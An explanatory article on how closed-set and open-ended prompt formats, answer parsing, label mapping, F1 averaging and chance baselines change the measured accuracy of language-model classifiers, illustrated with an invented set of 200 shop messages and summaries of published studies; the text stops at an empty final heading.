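# How closed-set and open-ended answer formats change the measured accuracy of language-model classifiers

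## Classification by prompt, and how it is scored

Classification means assigning each input, such as a customer's message or a scanned document, to one of a set of classes. The older method is to train a separate program for each task, often on thousands of inputs that people have labelled. A large language model, a general-purpose program that has learned to continue text, can classify inputs without this task-specific training. Someone describes the task in a prompt, adds the input, and reads the class from the model's reply. Social scientists now use these models to sort sentences from party manifestos by policy area and to code free-text survey answers.

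In the closed-set format, the prompt lists the permitted classes and the model must choose one. In the open-ended format, the prompt gives no list and the model names the class in its own words. The same model often scores differently on the same inputs under the two formats, partly because a list changes what the model can do and partly because the usual metrics treat an unexpected wording differently from a wrong choice.

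### From prompt to label

*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) defines the procedure formally. The prompt is a string containing an instruction, any labeled examples, and the input to classify, in that order. The model returns another string, which a parser (a fixed rule for reading replies) converts into either one of the classes or a parse failure. The measured score therefore depends on the parser as well as the model, because a correct answer that the parser can't interpret gets no credit.

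Parsers vary a good deal in strictness. One condition of *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a test of how well models review formal mathematics, accepts a reply only if it is exactly one of two permitted words, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. One test in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), an audit of a benchmark of scanned documents, is more lenient. It counts a label with a gloss in parentheses as that label, but treats a reply that hedges between two labels as unreadable.

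A researcher with a fixed list of classes can also avoid having to parse a generated answer. For its classification tasks, *TRACE* (2026), a study of language models for oncology, computes the probability the model assigns to each permitted label as a continuation of the prompt and takes the most probable label as the prediction. It averages the log-probability over the label's tokens, the word pieces a model reads and writes, so that long labels are not penalized for their length. This method always yields a valid class, but it has no open-ended counterpart because it needs a list of labels to compare.

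### Three prompts for one message

Take an invented message to an online shop: "You charged my card twice for one order." The shop files such messages under Billing.

An open-ended prompt might ask the model to state in a word or two what the message is about. The reply could be "Billing", but it could also be "Payments" or "Duplicate charge", which are out-of-list answers because neither is a class name in the shop's scheme. To score open-ended replies, the researcher needs a label mapping, which is a rule or a second model that converts them into the scored classes. The simplest mapping is exact matching, which accepts only the class name. Matching by meaning accepts more answers but introduces errors of its own.

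A closed-set prompt adds the line "Choose one of Billing, Delivery, Account, Fraud." Those names are the candidate list, which may also define each class. The three names that are wrong for this message are distractors. The third prompt keeps the list and adds a worked example before the message. A worked example is another input with its correct label, such as "My parcel never arrived" with the label Delivery. Research papers call it a demonstration or a shot, so a prompt without one is called "zero-shot". Without the middle prompt, the comparison would add the list and the example at the same time, and nobody could tell which one changed the score.

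Some published experiments include prompts that fall between the closed-set and open-ended formats. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested prompts with label names only, with worked examples only, and with both. Prompts with only examples are the in-between case, because they reveal the names of the classes they illustrate but not the others. When Mistral-7B sorted manifesto sentences into 49 possible classes, adding the list of label names to the examples reduced the share of answers with no valid label from 16.4% to 4.7%.

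Image classification uses the same prompt variants under other names. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) compares a "closed-world" prompt that lists all 1,000 classes of a dataset, a multiple-choice prompt with one right answer and three distractors, and an "open-world" prompt with no list. The open-world prompt still includes a few sample predictions to show the model how specific an answer should be.

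"Open-set" classification, an older term that is easy to confuse with "open-ended", means that some inputs belong to no listed class. It describes the data rather than the prompt, so either can occur without the other. Larson and Leach gave four models 2,909 documents that belonged to none of their benchmark's 16 classes, using a closed-set prompt with a seventeenth option, "none_of_the_above". The models rejected between 3% and 64% of the documents, depending on the model and the wording of the prompt. Mistral 7B produced unlisted labels such as "legal_document" more often than it chose "none_of_the_above", and Larson and Leach counted those labels as correct rejections, which is reasonable for documents that belong to no listed class. In the shop's data, every message belongs to one of the four classes, so an unlisted answer is at best another name for the right one.

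### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Accuracy is the share of all items that the model gets right. The other common metrics are calculated from three counts for each class: how many items belong to it ("true"), how many times the model answered with it ("predicted"), and how many of those answers were right ("correct").

- accuracy = correct answers over all classes / all items
- precision of a class = correct / predicted
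- recall of a class = correct / true
- F1 of a class = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
- macro-F1 = sum of the classes' F1 scores / number of classes

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either of them is low. Putting the counts into its formula gives a shorter form, and Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, uses it too:

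F1 = 2 × correct / (true + predicted)

Macro-F1 gives every class the same weight, however rare. Weighted F1 weights each class's score by its number of true items, so the common classes dominate. Opitz finds that it behaves similarly to accuracy and sees no clear reason to prefer it. The choice between the two averages can reverse a finding. Mishra and colleagues classified US news reports of protests and added retrieved examples to a prompt that already contained the class definitions. Mistral's weighted F1 on the development data rose from 0.639 to 0.691, while its macro-F1 fell from 0.382 to 0.343. Rare classes probably explain much of this difference. For documents in the class "demonstration", the retrieved examples included the right label only 12% of the time.

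A second formula, also called macro-F1, averages precision and recall over the classes and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz and Burst (2019) show in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that the two formulas can give scores that differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently. The list above uses the formula from *Metrics and scoring*, in the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library.

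### Two hundred invented messages

Suppose the shop has 200 messages, of which 100 are about Billing, 60 about Delivery, 30 about Account and 10 about Fraud. A model classifies all of them twice, once with the candidate list and once with an open-ended prompt scored by exact matching. The messages and results are invented.

| Class | True | Closed-set: correct | Closed-set: predicted | Closed-set: F1 | Open-ended: correct | Open-ended: predicted | Open-ended: F1 |
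|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 100 | 82 | 96 | 0.837 | 74 | 94 | 0.763 |
| Delivery | 60 | 46 | 64 | 0.742 | 36 | 52 | 0.643 |
| Account | 30 | 19 | 32 | 0.613 | 10 | 22 | 0.385 |
| Fraud | 10 | 3 | 8 | 0.333 | 0 | 2 | 0.000 |
| Out of list | – | – | 0 | – | – | 30 | – |
| Total | 200 | 150 | 200 | – | 120 | 200 | – |

Closed-set accuracy is 150/200, or 0.75, and open-ended accuracy is 120/200, or 0.60. Whether either accuracy is good depends partly on how accurate guessing would be. For Billing under the closed-set prompt, F1 is 2 × 82 / (100 + 96) = 0.837. The four F1 scores average 0.631 under the closed-set prompt and 0.448 under the open-ended prompt.

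Accuracy falls by 0.15 and macro-F1 by 0.18, and the rare classes account for the difference. Between the two formats the model loses 8 correct answers on Billing, 10 on Delivery, 9 on Account and 3 on Fraud. Each lost answer lowers accuracy by 1/200 in any class, but its effect on macro-F1 depends on the class, because macro-F1 weights all classes equally. The 8 lost Billing answers lower accuracy by 0.040 but macro-F1 by only 0.018, because Billing still has 74 correct answers. The 3 lost Fraud answers lower accuracy by 0.015 and macro-F1 by 0.083, because Fraud's F1, a quarter of the average, falls from 0.333 to zero. Account and Fraud together hold a fifth of the messages but account for about three quarters of the fall in macro-F1. They have little effect on weighted F1, which falls from 0.750 to 0.632, a smaller drop than accuracy's. Fraud has only ten messages, which is a thin basis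 for a quarter of the macro-F1 score.

### Answers outside the list

Under each format, the model gives 50 wrong answers that are on the list, so the difference in accuracy comes entirely from the 30 answers that are not on it. Exact matching marks all 30 as wrong and doesn't separate mistakes from correct answers worded differently, such as "Payments" for "Billing".

An out-of-list answer has a lopsided effect on the metrics. If the model replies "Payments" to the message about the double charge, Billing still has 100 true messages and gains no correct answer, so its recall suffers. But no class's predicted count goes up, and the reply enters nobody's precision. A wrong answer from inside the list does more damage. Had the model replied "Delivery" instead, Billing's recall would have suffered just as much, and Delivery's precision would have dropped as well, from 36/52 to 36/53. This is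 why weighted F1 falls less than accuracy in the example. (Billing's precision does fall between the formats, from 0.854 to 0.787, but the cause is the in-list answers: the model says "Billing" wrongly 20 times instead of 14, and rightly less often.)

Under the standard count, a parse failure adds only one error, a false negative (an item of the class that the model missed) for the item's true class. Published descriptions of this rule are not always reliable. Dwivedi and Soni, for example, say that a parse failure adds both a false negative and a false positive (an item wrongly given the class) to every class.

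Scoring a class that the model never predicts requires a convention. If the two wrong Fraud answers had also been outside the list, Fraud's precision would be 0/0, which is undefined, but the short formula would still give an F1 of 2 × 0 / (10 + 0) = 0. Scikit-learn's *f1_score* follows the short formula, so the score is undefined only when a class is absent from both the true labels and the predictions. By contrast, *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on sorting German survey answers into 22 categories, gives no F1 for Llama 3.2 on the category "learning" under two of its prompts, because the model never assigned that category. Leaving such classes out can inflate the average F1. Dropping Fraud, for example, would raise the open-ended macro-F1 from 0.448 to 0.597.

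The software can also make the score too low. By default, scikit-learn averages over every label that occurs in either the true labels or the predictions, so if a researcher passes it the raw replies, each out-of-list wording becomes an extra class with an F1 of zero. If all 30 out-of-list answers read "Payments", macro-F1 would be 0.358, an average over five classes. If those 30 answers used twelve different wordings, it would be 0.112, even though the model made no more errors. Listing the four classes in the function's "labels" setting prevents this.

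All the scores in the table count an out-of-list answer as an error, but papers differ on this. *TIPS* (2026), on detecting ill-posed questions, does the same and reports the share of valid answers separately. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) leaves unreadable answers out of F1, which matters little because they never exceed 2.7%. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) also leaves them out, but adds a penalized F1 that accounts for them. *LeanReviewBench* keeps failures in the denominator of accuracy but drops them from precision, recall and F1. In the shop example, leaving out the 30 out-of-list answers would raise open-ended accuracy from 0.60 to 120/170, or 0.71, and remove most of the gap between the formats without any change in the model.

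The survey data of von der Heyde and colleagues include a real case of this size under a closed-set prompt. Human coders had put 359 answers, among them "don't know" and "???", in the category "no reason". GPT-4o, given the 22 category names and no examples, returned no usable category for 219 of these and assigned 134 of the remaining 140 to "no reason". Von der Heyde and colleagues counted the 219 as misses, which gives a recall of 37% for the category. Excluding them would have raised recall to 96%, and they kept them in to avoid overstating performance on a category that the model had mostly failed to classify.

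## What guessing would score

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would score on the same items. One divided by the number of classes, which people often use as this baseline, is the expected accuracy of guessing each class with equal probability. For the shop's four classes, it is 0.25. Other ways of guessing do much better on the same 200 messages without reading them, and a guesser with high accuracy can have a low macro-F1.

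### Three ways to guess

A uniform guesser picks each of the four classes with probability 1/4, so its expected accuracy is 0.25. Yauney and Mimno (2024) prove in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* that class sizes don't affect expected accuracy under uniform guessing, for any number of classes. F1, however, depends on class size. The guesser answers "Billing" about 50 times and is right about 25 times, so its F1 for that class is 2 × 25 / (100 + 50) = 0.333. It also answers "Fraud" about 50 times but is right only 2.5 times on average, for an F1 of 2 × 2.5 / (10 + 50) = 0.083. The mean F1 over the four classes is 0.219.

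A second guesser always answers "Billing". It gets 100 of the 200 messages right, for an accuracy of 0.50. Billing's F1 is 2 × 100 / (100 + 200) = 0.667 and the other three classes score zero, so macro-F1 is 0.167.

The third guesser answers in proportion to class size: "Billing" half the time, "Delivery" 30% of the time, and so on. Its accuracy is 0.50² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025) derives the F1 scores of this guesser. Precision and recall for each class equal the class's share of the data, so F1 does too. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores, and the four shares add up to one, so it is 0.25 however unequal the shares are.

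| Guesser | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.250 | 0.219 | 0.281 |
| Always "Billing" | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| In proportion to class size | 0.365 | 0.250 | 0.365 |

Always answering "Billing" is the best of the three by accuracy and the worst by macro-F1. (The F1 scores here come from expected counts, and any single run of guesses would scatter around them.)

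Opitz proves that no guesser can expect a macro-F1 above 1/k, where k is the number of classes. Under guessing, a class's F1 is the harmonic mean of its share of the data and its share of the guesses. A harmonic mean is never larger than the ordinary mean, and across all classes the ordinary means add up to 1. Macro-F1 is the average of the k class scores, so it is at most 1/k, and it reaches 1/k only if each class's two shares are equal. Accuracy and weighted F1 have no upper limit that depends on k alone. If 95% of the messages were about Billing, always answering Billing would have an accuracy of 0.95.

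The other formula called macro-F1, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, gives the uniform guesser 0.25 instead of 0.219. Opitz and Burst scored uniform guessers on 1,000 simulated two-class datasets with a 95-to-5 split. The two formulas produced different rankings of these guessers (the rank correlation was 0.69), even though none of them had any skill. A chance baseline therefore has to be calculated with the same formula as the score it is compared with.

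The right guesser to compare against depends on the question. The uniform guesser requires only the candidate list, which is all that a closed-set prompt supplies, while the other two require some information about class sizes. The shop could easily get that by counting last month's messages, so for practical use the accuracy to beat is 0.50. The open-ended prompt's accuracy of 0.60 is only modestly better, but its macro-F1 of 0.448 is far above that of all three guessers.

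### The model's own habits

A model that ignored the messages would probably not guess in any of these three ways. It would have habits of its own, such as a liking for the first class on the list. The accuracy that such habits earn is easy to calculate:

habit baseline = sum over classes of (true share × predicted share)

Under the closed-set prompt, the invented model's predicted shares are 0.48 for Billing, 0.32 for Delivery, 0.16 for Account and 0.04 for Fraud. If its answers were unrelated to the messages, a message would be about Billing and be labeled "Billing" with probability 0.50 × 0.48 = 0.24. Adding the matching probabilities for the other three classes gives an expected accuracy of 0.362.

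Shuffling estimates the same number without a formula. The researcher randomly reassigns the model's 200 answers among the messages, scores the result, and repeats this many times. The average accuracy will be close to 0.362. The method works for any metric, and the average macro-F1 here would be about 0.25.

The habit baseline is also the chance term in Cohen's kappa, an older measure of agreement between two annotators. Opitz writes kappa as (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), which for the closed-set prompt is (0.75 − 0.362) / (1 − 0.362) = 0.61. A good classifier's predicted shares resemble the true shares because it has read the messages. The baseline counts this resemblance as habit, so it can be higher than the score the model would get without reading them.

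### Floors for open-ended answers

Without a list, a guesser that produces arbitrary phrases will almost never produce "Billing" or "Account", so its accuracy under exact matching is close to zero. But a model can still match a label exactly without understanding the message. "Billing" is an obvious answer for a message to a shop, and a model that gave it every time would score 0.50. The open-ended answers in the example have predicted shares of 0.47, 0.26, 0.11 and 0.01, with the remaining 0.15 out of list. Shuffling these answers among the messages would give an accuracy of 0.33. The closed-set habit baseline is 0.032 higher, which is about a fifth of the 0.15 gap in accuracy between the formats.

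The floor also depends on the label mapping. Suppose the researcher replaces exact matching with a second model that assigns every reply to one of the four classes, and that this model assigns 70% of meaningless answers to Billing and 10% to each of the others. Meaningless answers would then score 0.70 × 0.50 + 0.10 × (0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.40, well above the 0.25 of a uniform guesser, solely because of how the second model assigns them.

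Even if the 30 out-of-list answers were meaningless, the mapping would mark 12 of them as correct and raise open-ended accuracy from 0.60 to 0.66, assuming their messages had the same mix of classes as the rest. A researcher can measure this effect by applying the mapping to replies that the model wrote for other messages and counting how many it marks as correct.

### The correction for guessing

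Some researchers subtract the chance score instead of printing it alongside. The classic correction treats every item as one the model either knows or guesses uniformly. If it knows a share K and there are k classes, its accuracy is

A = K + (1 − K) / k

Solving for K gives

K = (A − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With four classes, correcting for guessing lowers an accuracy of 0.75 to 0.50/0.75 = 0.667. The model would get 150 of the 200 messages right if it classified 133 correctly without guessing and guessed on the other 67, getting about 17 of those right.

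Negative marking in school exams is another form of the same formula. A right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses 1/(k − 1), so blind guessing earns zero on average. The closed-set prompt's 150 right and 50 wrong answers earn 150 − 50/3 = 133.3 points, or 0.667 per message. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, uses this form, while *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, uses the first. Both correct each question separately because the number of options varies, and a right answer is stronger evidence of ability when there are ten options than when there are two.

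The correction multiplies the error rate by k/(k − 1), so it can widen a gap between two scores as well as narrow it. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, compared three-class and four-class schemes for sorting memorized texts. They balanced the classes, so a uniform guesser's F1 is 1/3 or 1/4. The lowest F1 of any class was 89.0% in the best three-class scheme and 72.8% in the best four-class scheme. After correction, these scores were 83.6% and 63.7%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 20 even though the four-class scheme had the lower chance score.

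When the classes are unequal in size, the corrected score depends on which guesser the researcher subtracts. The shop's 0.75 becomes 0.667 against the uniform guesser, 0.61 against one that picks each class as often as the model does, and 0.50 against one that always answers "Billing". Sharma and colleagues subtract the guesser that follows class sizes, and use weighted F1 instead of accuracy. In one of their comparisons, this correction reverses the ranking. They trained two versions of a small model to detect biased patterns of thought in people's messages to therapists, one on labels from GPT-4o and the other on labels from human annotators. They tested each version against labels from the same source as its training labels. The GPT-4o version had the higher weighted F1, 0.800 compared with 0.778. After correction it had the lower score, 0.469 compared with 0.503, because its labels were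 less evenly spread across the classes and so easier to guess. Sharma and colleagues conclude that training on the language model's labels gave better results on every dataset and task, but this pair is an exception.

### Ruling out some of the options

The correction is weak because it assumes that a model either can identify the right class or guesses at random among all of them. Suppose a model can identify the class of 100 messages. For another 100, it can exclude two of the four classes and guesses between the remaining two. It gets 50 of those right, so its accuracy is 0.75 and the formula gives K = 0.667, although the model can identify the class of only half the messages. The formula can also give too low a figure. If a model never guesses and its 50 wrong answers are all confident mistakes, none of its correct answers came from luck, and the accuracy of 0.75 needs no correction.

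Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested the assumption that answer options help only through blind guessing. They gave 27 models questions with and without options. If the assumption held, a model's score with four options would be its open-ended score × 0.75 + 0.25. Nearly every model scored higher. One innocent explanation is that a model works out an answer, doesn't find it among the options, and picks the closest, but Raman and colleagues saw this in about 23% of the questions that a reasoning model got right only with the options.

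The same calculation for the shop predicts a closed-set accuracy of 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.25 = 0.70, and the model scored 0.75. The model may have gained the extra 0.05 by ruling out classes, but some of the 30 out-of-list answers may also have been right answers in other words, which the formula counts as cases where the model didn't know the answer.

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*. They combined the options from several multiple-choice questions about the same passage into one list and asked the model to assign an answer to each question. With five questions of four options each, the list has 20 entries, and the chance of guessing an answer correctly falls from 1/4 to 1/20. The longer list should not lower the score of a model that recognizes the right answer, but a model that relied on excluding three weak alternatives now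 has many more to exclude.

On QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost only 0.03 in accuracy, while Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b lost the most, 0.24 each. Blind guessing accounts for far less than 0.24. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.704 on the ordinary questions, which the correction turns into K = 0.605. If it had known 60.5% of the answers and guessed the rest from a list of 20, it would have scored about 0.63 on the pooled questions, but it scored 0.467. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same calculation predicts 0.94, close to its actual score of 0.923. The correction is therefore least reliable for weaker models, which guess the most.

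Eltahir and colleagues tested whether the longer list itself lowered accuracy. They kept the list the same length but replaced all the wrong options with right answers to unrelated questions. Every text model scored at least as well on QuALITY as it had on the ordinary questions, so length alone did not lower accuracy. But pooling also adds tempting wrong answers from neighboring questions, so the drop in accuracy reflects both those answers and the loss of help from elimination.

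Elimination scoring, a long-established exam method, measures partial knowledge separately. The test-taker marks options as wrong and earns the share of distractors ruled out, or nothing if the right answer is among the options marked. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied this and other exam rules to 31 models. Elimination scoring changed the ranking of the models more than rewording the ordinary prompt did, while negative marking left it close to the ranking by accuracy, as one would expect of models that seldom abstain. If every question has the same number of options and every model answers every question, negative marking only rescales accuracy and can't change the ranking.

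### The luckiest of ten prompts

Researchers often try several prompts and report the best one. This raises the score that luck alone could produce, because the best of ten guessers does better than a typical guesser. Yauney and Mimno propose to compare the best of t prompts with the best of t independent uniform guessers. Let F(c) be the probability that one guesser gets at most c of n items right. The best of t guessers gets at most c right only if all of them do, which has probability F(c)^t. The expected best accuracy is then

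(1/n) × sum over c from 0 to n of c × [F(c)^t − F(c − 1)^t]

with F(−1) = 0. For the shop's 200 messages, four classes and ten prompts, this comes to about 0.30, or 60 right answers instead of 50. With 200 prompts it would be about 0.34. More data brings it down again: with 1,000 messages and ten prompts it is about 0.27.

Yauney and Mimno tried 200 sets of worked examples for each of six small language models on 16 tasks, with one, two or four examples per prompt, for a total of 288 experiments. The best prompt beat the ordinary chance score in 255 experiments, but in 56 of those (22%) it did no better than the stricter baseline, the score of the luckiest random guesser. The problem was smaller in published prompt searches that they reanalyzed. In one set of experiments with ten prompts each, only 3.3% of the results above ordinary chance fell below the stricter baseline. In a search over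 320 prompt templates, 9.8% did.

This baseline applies to the data on which the researcher chose the prompt. On fresh data the baseline returns to 0.25, because the researcher didn't choose the prompt by its score there. Readers can rarely calculate the baseline themselves because papers usually leave out the number of prompts tried. Yauney and Mimno looked at 20 conference papers that used worked examples in prompts and found three that reported the maximum score over several prompts. Only one of the three reported how many times its researchers had used the validation data.

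In the shop example, 0.30 is too strict in one respect, because ten wordings of one prompt tend to produce similar answers and so leave less room for luck than ten independent guessers. But it is also far below the 0.50 that always answering "Billing" would score. A search over prompts could settle on one that merely pushes the model towards the largest class, and that prompt would pass the test easily. Yauney and Mimno leave an F1 version of the test to future work.

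### Legal questions with the question removed

The baselines so far come from arithmetic, but an input-blind baseline comes from running a model with the item hidden. The largest such study in law is Ovcharov's *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), which uses 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges, each with an official answer. One question asks which acts a child under 14 may perform independently, and its options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first matches the wording of the law, so someone who knows the civil code could pick it without seeing the question.

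Ovcharov showed the options alone to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, in eight random orders per question. Haiku chose the right option 38.3% of the time, against a chance level of 25%. It was right in all eight orders on 1,419 questions, while random guessing would be expected to do that on fewer than one. Ovcharov then removed the questions that Haiku had answered correctly five or more times, along with a few that had too many unreadable replies. On the 8,128 questions that remained, Haiku's accuracy from the options alone was 20.4%.

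Twelve other models then answered the remaining questions blind. GPT-5.6 scored 0.515 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.320, so the filter had made the set hard to guess for Haiku but not for stronger models. The other ten scored between 0.225 and 0.292. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest score of these ten, but it answered "A" to 92% of the questions, and A is the right answer to 29% of them. Its score should therefore be compared with its habit baseline rather than with 0.25. That baseline, calculated as for the shop but with option letters in place of classes, is 0.287, which leaves an excess of 0.005. The excess was 0.265 for GPT-5.6, 0.081 for Sonnet 4.6, and at most 0.015 for the other models. In November 2026 Ovcharov added five models, and two of them also had a large excess, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.240 and GPT-5.4 with 0.105.

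To see whether the result depended on the wording of the prompt, Ovcharov repeated the blind test with five wordings on 400 of the remaining questions:

| Prompt | GPT-5.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.524 | 0.343 | 0.255 |
| Only "choose one option" | 0.463 | 0.323 | 0.265 |
| Without the word "legal" | 0.490 | 0.310 | 0.236 |
| Instruction in English | 0.521 | 0.325 | 0.240 |
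| Described as a guessing task | 0.479 | 0.330 | 0.220 |

GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 score above 0.25 with every wording, while Nova Pro's score is indistinguishable from 0.25 with all of them. Changing the wording moves a model's score by 0.03 to 0.06, much less than the difference in scores between the models.

Another check keeps position preference from raising mean accuracy above chance. Ovcharov put the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores what the options say, its accuracy for each answer position equals the rate at which it picks that position. The four rates add up to one, so their mean is 0.25 whichever positions the model favors. Sonnet 4.6 strongly favored the last position, and its accuracy ran from 0.122 with the answer first to 0.650 with the answer last. Its mean was 0.357, clearly above chance. GPT-5.6 had almost no position preference and a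 mean of 0.502. Nova Pro's mean of 0.271 was within the range of chance.

The questions had been public since July 2024, so the stronger models might have memorized them. To check, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked the models to supply it, because they could not deduce an examiner's invented wording from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the option almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, which suggests some exposure. But it did no better in the blind test on those questions than on the others, so memorization is an unlikely explanation, though Ovcharov had no equally strong model with older training data to confirm this.

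The leak occurs only when the options make sense by themselves. On LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, the options are references such as "i and iii" to statements in the question, and GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 0.228 blind. A fixed candidate list is closer to LEXam. The shop's four class names are the same for every message, so a model that sees only the list can't tell one message from another, and on average it can't beat the 0.50 it would score by always answering "Billing". Multiple-choice tests usually have new distractors for each question, and general benchmarks of this kind leak too.

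## What a candidate list tells the model

A candidate list shown next to a message can affect a model's answer in at least five ways. It shows which wording the scorer accepts, how specific an answer should be, and which differences between messages matter. It also lets the model rule out classes, and the model may favor some class names because it already associates them with words in the message. Any of these effects can raise the score, but some only make the task easier without helping the model recognize anything more in the message.

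### The accepted wording

Suppose a model has to name the piece of furniture in a description, and the correct class is "sofa". The model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "chair", 0.25 to "couch" and 0.20 to "sofa", and spreads the remaining 0.25 over other words. Its most likely answer is "chair", which is wrong, even though "couch" and "sofa" mean the same thing and have a combined probability of 0.45.

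*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this effect. One of its examples compares the probabilities that GPT-3 assigns to two possible answers when asked for the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 favors "USA" over "Canada", but it favors "Canada" over "U.S. of A.", because "U.S. of A." is a rare way to write the country's name.

In the furniture example, a more lenient label mapping doesn't help if the model always gives its most likely answer, because that answer is "chair". It helps only if the model samples answers in proportion to their probabilities. Exact matching would then count 20% of the answers as correct, and a mapping that accepts "couch" would count 45%.

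Restricting the output doesn't repair it either. In constrained decoding, the software blocks every token that can't lead to a permitted answer. With only "sofa" and "chair" permitted, their probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, and "chair" still leads by three to two. The scoring method of *TRACE*, which compares the probabilities of the permitted labels, has the same weakness if the prompt doesn't list them. A model that reads both names in the prompt, on the other hand, can move the probability of "couch" to "sofa":

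| | couch | sofa | chair | other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended prompt | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Output restricted to two words | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Both words listed in the prompt | 0 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The last row assumes that the model moves all of the probability of "couch" to "sofa" and changes nothing else. The correct answer then becomes the most probable one. This kind of gain comes from an easier task and not from better recognition of sofas, since the model already gave the concept a probability of 0.45.

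Many researchers both list the classes in the prompt and constrain the output, but the constraint may add little once the classes are listed. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, studied how well models apply codebooks, the documents that define classes for human annotators. In early experiments they biased the output towards words in the prompt, which helped very slightly on manifesto sentences and not at all on their two other datasets.

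Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, derive a test for whether competition could have changed an answer. It can't have done so if

1 − (total probability of the listed answers) < (probability of the top listed answer) − (probability of the runner-up)

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The remaining 0.10 is too little to close the 0.20 lead, even if it all belonged to synonyms of "puddle". In the open-ended furniture example, 0.50 is left over and the lead is 0.10, so competition could have changed the answer, but failing the test doesn't prove that it did. If the 0.25 on other words were all on "armchair", the concept of a chair would have 0.55, and "chair" would be the model's answer even without competition.

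Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction for models that don't see the options. They divide each option's probability by its probability after a generic prompt without the question. Suppose "sofa" has a probability of 0.20 with the description and 0.02 without it, while "chair" has 0.30 and 0.06. The ratios are 10 and 5, so "sofa" wins. If the probability of "sofa" without the description were 0.05, its ratio would be 4 and "chair" would win, as it does without the correction. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that compensating for how rare a word is need not give the same result as adding up the probabilities of its synonyms.

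Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the correction gave the best or joint best accuracy on 63% to 87% of the datasets, depending on the model. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on a question-classification task from 47.2% to 58.4% but lowered accuracy on news topics from 75.4% to 74.7%.

The evidence that competition explains the gains is less clear. To remove competition, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a cause-and-effect test so that the model scored the same sentence after each possible answer. They conclude that competition was the main reason uncorrected probabilities performed poorly. Averaged over their eight models, however, reversing the test raised uncorrected accuracy only from 71.9% to 72.7%, while the correction had reached 74.8% on the original version. The reversal therefore recovered about a quarter of the correction's gain, though it also made the sentences less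 natural, which may have hidden part of the effect of removing competition.

Wiegreffe and colleagues measured how listing the answer options affects six models. On MMLU, a test with four options per question, the models assigned almost no probability to the options when the prompt contained neither the question nor the list. Adding the list alone raised the options' total probability to 67% on average, and adding the question raised it by only another 3 percentage points. But accuracy rose by 5.9 points from the list and 11.9 from the question. So the list mostly helped the models answer with one of the options, and the question did more to help them choose the right one.

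Two older models without instruction training, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, were most accurate when the prompt didn't list the options. FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, which were trained to follow instructions, needed the list to do well. When the prompt included the list and two worked examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of the instruction-trained models' answers. Current chat models are also trained this way, so competition is probably a minor problem for them when the prompt lists the options, though it can still lower their open-ended scores.

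### How specific the answer should be

"Animal", "dog" and "beagle" can all be correct labels for one picture, and an open-ended prompt may not specify which one the scorer wants. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) varied only the level of detail in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*. They asked four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to classify what one political actor did to another in a news report, using a prompt that listed 15 classes, such as "threaten", "protest" and "aid". They then converted the models' answers to four broader classes and to just two, cooperation and conflict.

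With class names alone, mean macro-F1 was 0.457 for 15 classes, 0.597 for four and 0.893 for two. Guessing explains part of the rise, because a guesser's expected macro-F1 can reach 0.5 with two classes but only 0.067 with 15. The rest comes from confusions that no longer count as errors. For example, a model that mistakes a protest for a threat is wrong with 15 classes but right with two, because both are forms of conflict.

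From a list of 15 names, a model can infer that "conflict" is too broad an answer. Knowing the required level of detail helps mainly if the model can already tell protests from threats, in which case the gain comes from a clearer task. To measure this effect separately, a researcher can state the level without listing the classes, for example by asking for the breed of a dog. The sample predictions in the open-world image prompt described earlier also indicate the level this way. If such a hint closes most of the gap between the formats, the gap came mostly from not knowing the level of detail rather than not having the names.

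### Which difference matters

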